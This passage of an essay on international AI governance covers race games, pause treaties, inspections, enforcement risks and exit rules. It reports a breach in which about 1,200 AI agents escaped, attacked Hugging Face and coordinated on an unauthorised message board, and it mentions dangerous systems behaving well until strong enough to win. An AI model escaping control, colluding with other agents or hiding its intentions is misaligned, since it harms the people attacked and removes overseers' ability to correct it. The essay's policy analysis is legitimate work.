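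Matthew Barnett, also commenting on Sharpe's post, denies that AI developers face a coordination problem. He argues that extinction would kill the racers too and that the benefits of AI would be widely shared, so companies race because they judge the risks and benefits differently. He is right that a racer, unlike a factory dumping its waste, can't push the whole danger onto others. But in the game, a state that races still ignores the other state's losses. At the lower risks, the two states end up worse off than if both had held back, even though they agree about every figure.

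*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) studies a more detailed game of this kind. A state can race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause, which is slower but carries no risk. The game's four variables are the gap in capability between the states, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of a safe win, and how uncertain the technology is.

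For two equal states in a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty, their formulas give these results:

- If a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause.
- Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because each state is less sure that sprinting will win. If one state has a large lead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it. When the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, this happens if a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

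These results refute the claim that self-interest always favours racing, but they support abstention less than they seem to. In this model, a state that pauses still wins 18% of the time against an equal rival that races, and if both states pause, one of them still builds a safe superintelligence. "Pausing" therefore means developing AI slowly and safely. If it meant giving up, so that the rival was certain to win, joining the race would no longer add to the risk in the model, and a self-interested state would have no reason to pause alone, however bad the catastrophe.

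Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge leaving out third countries, later moves, domestic politics, and the possibility that the loser builds superintelligence afterwards. They argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, and cite public statements, polls and the founding of national AI safety institutes. This is evidence of concern, but a government sacrifices far less by founding an institute than by giving up a race.

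The reaction to Amodei's September essay was discouraging. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. However, Amodei notes that the White House has since agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

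Companies can't easily solve the problem without governments. Holland & Knight warn that American courts might treat an agreement to slow down as an illegal deal between competitors to restrict output. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that subscribers have already sued over an alleged deal of this kind. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing would protect established companies by burdening new ones with rules they can't afford. That worry is fair when established companies help write the rules. It applies less to a ban on superintelligence, which would stop those companies from building the product they most want to build.

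### Checking and enforcing an agreement

Inspections could give each state the confidence it needs that its rival is also abstaining. Scher and colleagues propose a council that the United States and China would lead at first. Each would be free to gather its own intelligence on the other. Inspectors would have physical access to the chips in large data centres. Governments would search for hidden chips by examining sales records and electricity use.

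Tracking new chips wouldn't be enough. Old chips will soon be a small share of the world's computing power, but there could still be enough of them for a secret project. Scher and colleagues also admit that leaving monitored data centres in place would let a state that abandoned the agreement resume AI development quickly. If governments dismantled the data centres and chip factories, a state that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but people would lose the AI they already use.

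Peter Barnett cites the START treaties as a hopeful precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust. AI may be harder to inspect, because states may keep chips in secret military buildings, and even an honest state would have to prove that it had no hidden chips.

Where states want to cheat even if their rivals are honest, inspections have to come with penalties. In the game's lower-risk case, a state gains 5 by racing alone. If inspectors had a 50% chance of catching it, the penalty would have to exceed 10, the value of winning, to deter it. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and escalate to disrupting the project if those failed.

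### Losing the ability to stop

An agreement like this may not remain possible for long. Peter Barnett asks what could prevent governments from restraining AI even if they all wanted to, and his main concern is that running a model is easier to hide than training one. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide, while running the finished model takes only a few.

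Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control far more hardware than before. They can't solve this by ordering the developer to delete the model, because nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. Training leaves many copies on different machines, and even the largest openly available models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

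Better training methods may also undermine limits on computing power faster than Scher and colleagues assume. They expect the computing power needed for a given level of ability to fall by a factor of 3 each year, but Barnett cites estimates as high as 60. At the slower rate, 16 chips could do the work that takes 100,000 today after about eight years, and at the faster rate after about two.

Barnett sorts these changes by how easily people could undo them:

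- **Almost impossible to undo:** better training methods, and the creation or release of a dangerous model.
- **Difficult:** the spread of untracked chips, chip factories in many more countries, and a society that depends on AI.
- **Reversible:** the political influence of AI companies, a refusal to allow inspections, and an unwillingness to punish cheats.

He doesn't claim to know when it will be too late. Nobody can say how many untracked chips are too many, or measure a model's abilities before training it, so governments might pass the point of no return and find out only afterwards. He recommends keeping chip production concentrated, building location trackers into new chips, renting out computing power instead of selling chips to small buyers, and requiring developers to report what their systems can do.

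Barnett works for an organisation that wants AI development to stop, but someone who wants it to continue could accept much of this proposal. The measures don't stop anyone from training a model, and they would keep a future ban possible if the evidence of risk grew stronger. But location trackers and reporting rules create a surveillance system before anyone has shown that it is needed, and a government could misuse it.

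### The dangers of enforcement

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a coordinated halt with three alternatives. In a national project, the United States races for control of AI. Under a light touch, companies continue much as they do now. Under a threat of sabotage, states hold each other back by threatening to damage rival projects. These are their ratings of the dangers:

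| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are judgements by two people who favour a halt. The low rating for war seems right if every important state joins willingly, but it is harder to accept if one refuses, because Peter Barnett's later paper says that stopping that state might, in extreme cases, take military force.

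Suppose that enforcing a ban created a 5% chance of nuclear war, and that survivors of such a war had a 5% chance of never recovering. Enforcement would then add 0.25 percentage points of existential risk. Someone who thinks the ban would cut the risk from AI from 10% to 5% might accept that, although a 5% chance of nuclear war would be dreadful in itself. For someone who puts the risk from AI at 0.1%, enforcement would add more than twice the risk the ban was meant to remove. People who disagree about AI will therefore disagree about how far to go in enforcing a ban, even if they agree about the risks of war.

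The other danger is concentrated power, since an authority that can inspect every large data centre and question researchers could become oppressive. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because fewer than ten people might control an obedient superintelligence, which would give them unrivalled power. They would limit the authority's powers by law, share control between states and require openness. Their reply is persuasive for anyone who expects a superintelligence soon, but someone who expects AI to remain a normal technology would compare the authority with today's competing companies and find it much more frightening.

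### Accidents as a route to a ban

If governments won't agree to a ban now, a serious accident might change their minds. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that people who want a ban should prepare to use accidents to win support for one, a strategy they call accident leveraging. They also argue that efforts to prevent small accidents could backfire, because people are unlikely to support stopping AI if they never see it do harm.

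Sterri and Skjelbred object in *Automation and Its Discontents* that letting people come to harm for an uncertain future benefit seems wrong. They add that companies can describe a small accident as a technical fault that they have fixed, while a very large one may come too late. There may also be no warning, if a dangerous system behaves well until it is strong enough to win.

Cappelen and colleagues answer that they don't support causing accidents or, in the morally important sense, allowing them. They want more effort to go into using accidents to change policy after they happen. This is a good defence of drafting laws in advance, but it is less convincing if the effort comes from people who would otherwise have prevented the accident. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their strategy may make accidents more likely.

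The Hugging Face breach was a fair test of the idea. Holland & Knight report that about 1,200 agents escaped, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. Amodei gave the breach as one of his two main reasons for slowing down, and warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the whole internet. But he asked for pacing rather than a ban. Experts also disagreed about whether the AI or its developers were to blame, much as Sterri and Skjelbred would have predicted. An accident that killed people might have more effect, but nobody can plan on one that is frightening enough to have that effect and still small enough to survive.

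Sterri and Skjelbred would instead rely on unemployment to create support for a ban. They argue that if AI took many jobs quickly, workers around the world might unite to demand one. Slow change gives people time to adapt, so Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that supporters of a ban might favour faster automation in the short run. They concede that this could increase terrorism, authoritarianism and the risk of war, and that the plan might fail if the public found out about it.

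Resistance to automation has a poor historical record. Cappelen and colleagues point out that the Luddites failed to stop textile machines in England. Their best example of a lasting success is New Jersey, where drivers still may not pump their own petrol. Unemployed Americans also have little influence on Chinese policy, and AI becomes harder to give up as an economy depends on it more. A plan that requires secretly hurting workers to win their support would be wrong even if it could succeed.

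### Ending abstention

States will be more willing to start abstaining if they know how it can end. Scher and colleagues would lift their restrictions once researchers had spent years solving problems in AI safety and agreed that their methods worked. They would also require strong controls on misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored project to build the technology. They expect this might take decades.

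Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in arms control and environmental treaties, and found none that set out conditions for ending the whole agreement because it had succeeded. They mostly say how one state can leave. Finke rates possible rules for relaxing limits on AI by how accurately they track the danger, how easily states can verify them, how much freedom they leave to each state, and whether similar rules have worked before:

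| Rule for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

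The rating for a period without incidents looks generous. Finke admits that safe behaviour under the limits may not show that AI would be safe without them, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose. Progress on safety is the best measure of the danger but the hardest to define. States could ask a council of experts, though they might not accept its answer. They could also require developers to pass a specific test, but companies would then work to pass it whether or not that made AI safer.

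Finke therefore recommends leaving the question open at first. The limits would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. If the members couldn't agree on conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest large data centre took to build. The notice period would give the other members time to respond if a country outside the agreement suddenly caught up.

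Withdrawal clauses can also undo an agreement. The United States used one in 2002 to leave the treaty limiting missile defences, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, although many states don't recognise its departure. Finke would omit a withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

The voting rule matters as much as the time limit. Suppose an agreement has ten members, each with an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking the danger has passed. If the agreement ends unless all ten vote to extend it, the chance that it ends too early is 65%, the same as if ten companies could each launch alone. If it continues unless all ten vote to relax it, that chance falls to one in ten billion, but one overcautious member could keep it in force forever. Requiring six votes to relax it would reduce the chance of ending too early to about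 0.015% without giving anyone a veto. Finke suggests a similar compromise, in which a chosen group of members could decide for all. The United States and China would probably insist on belonging to that group and having a veto.
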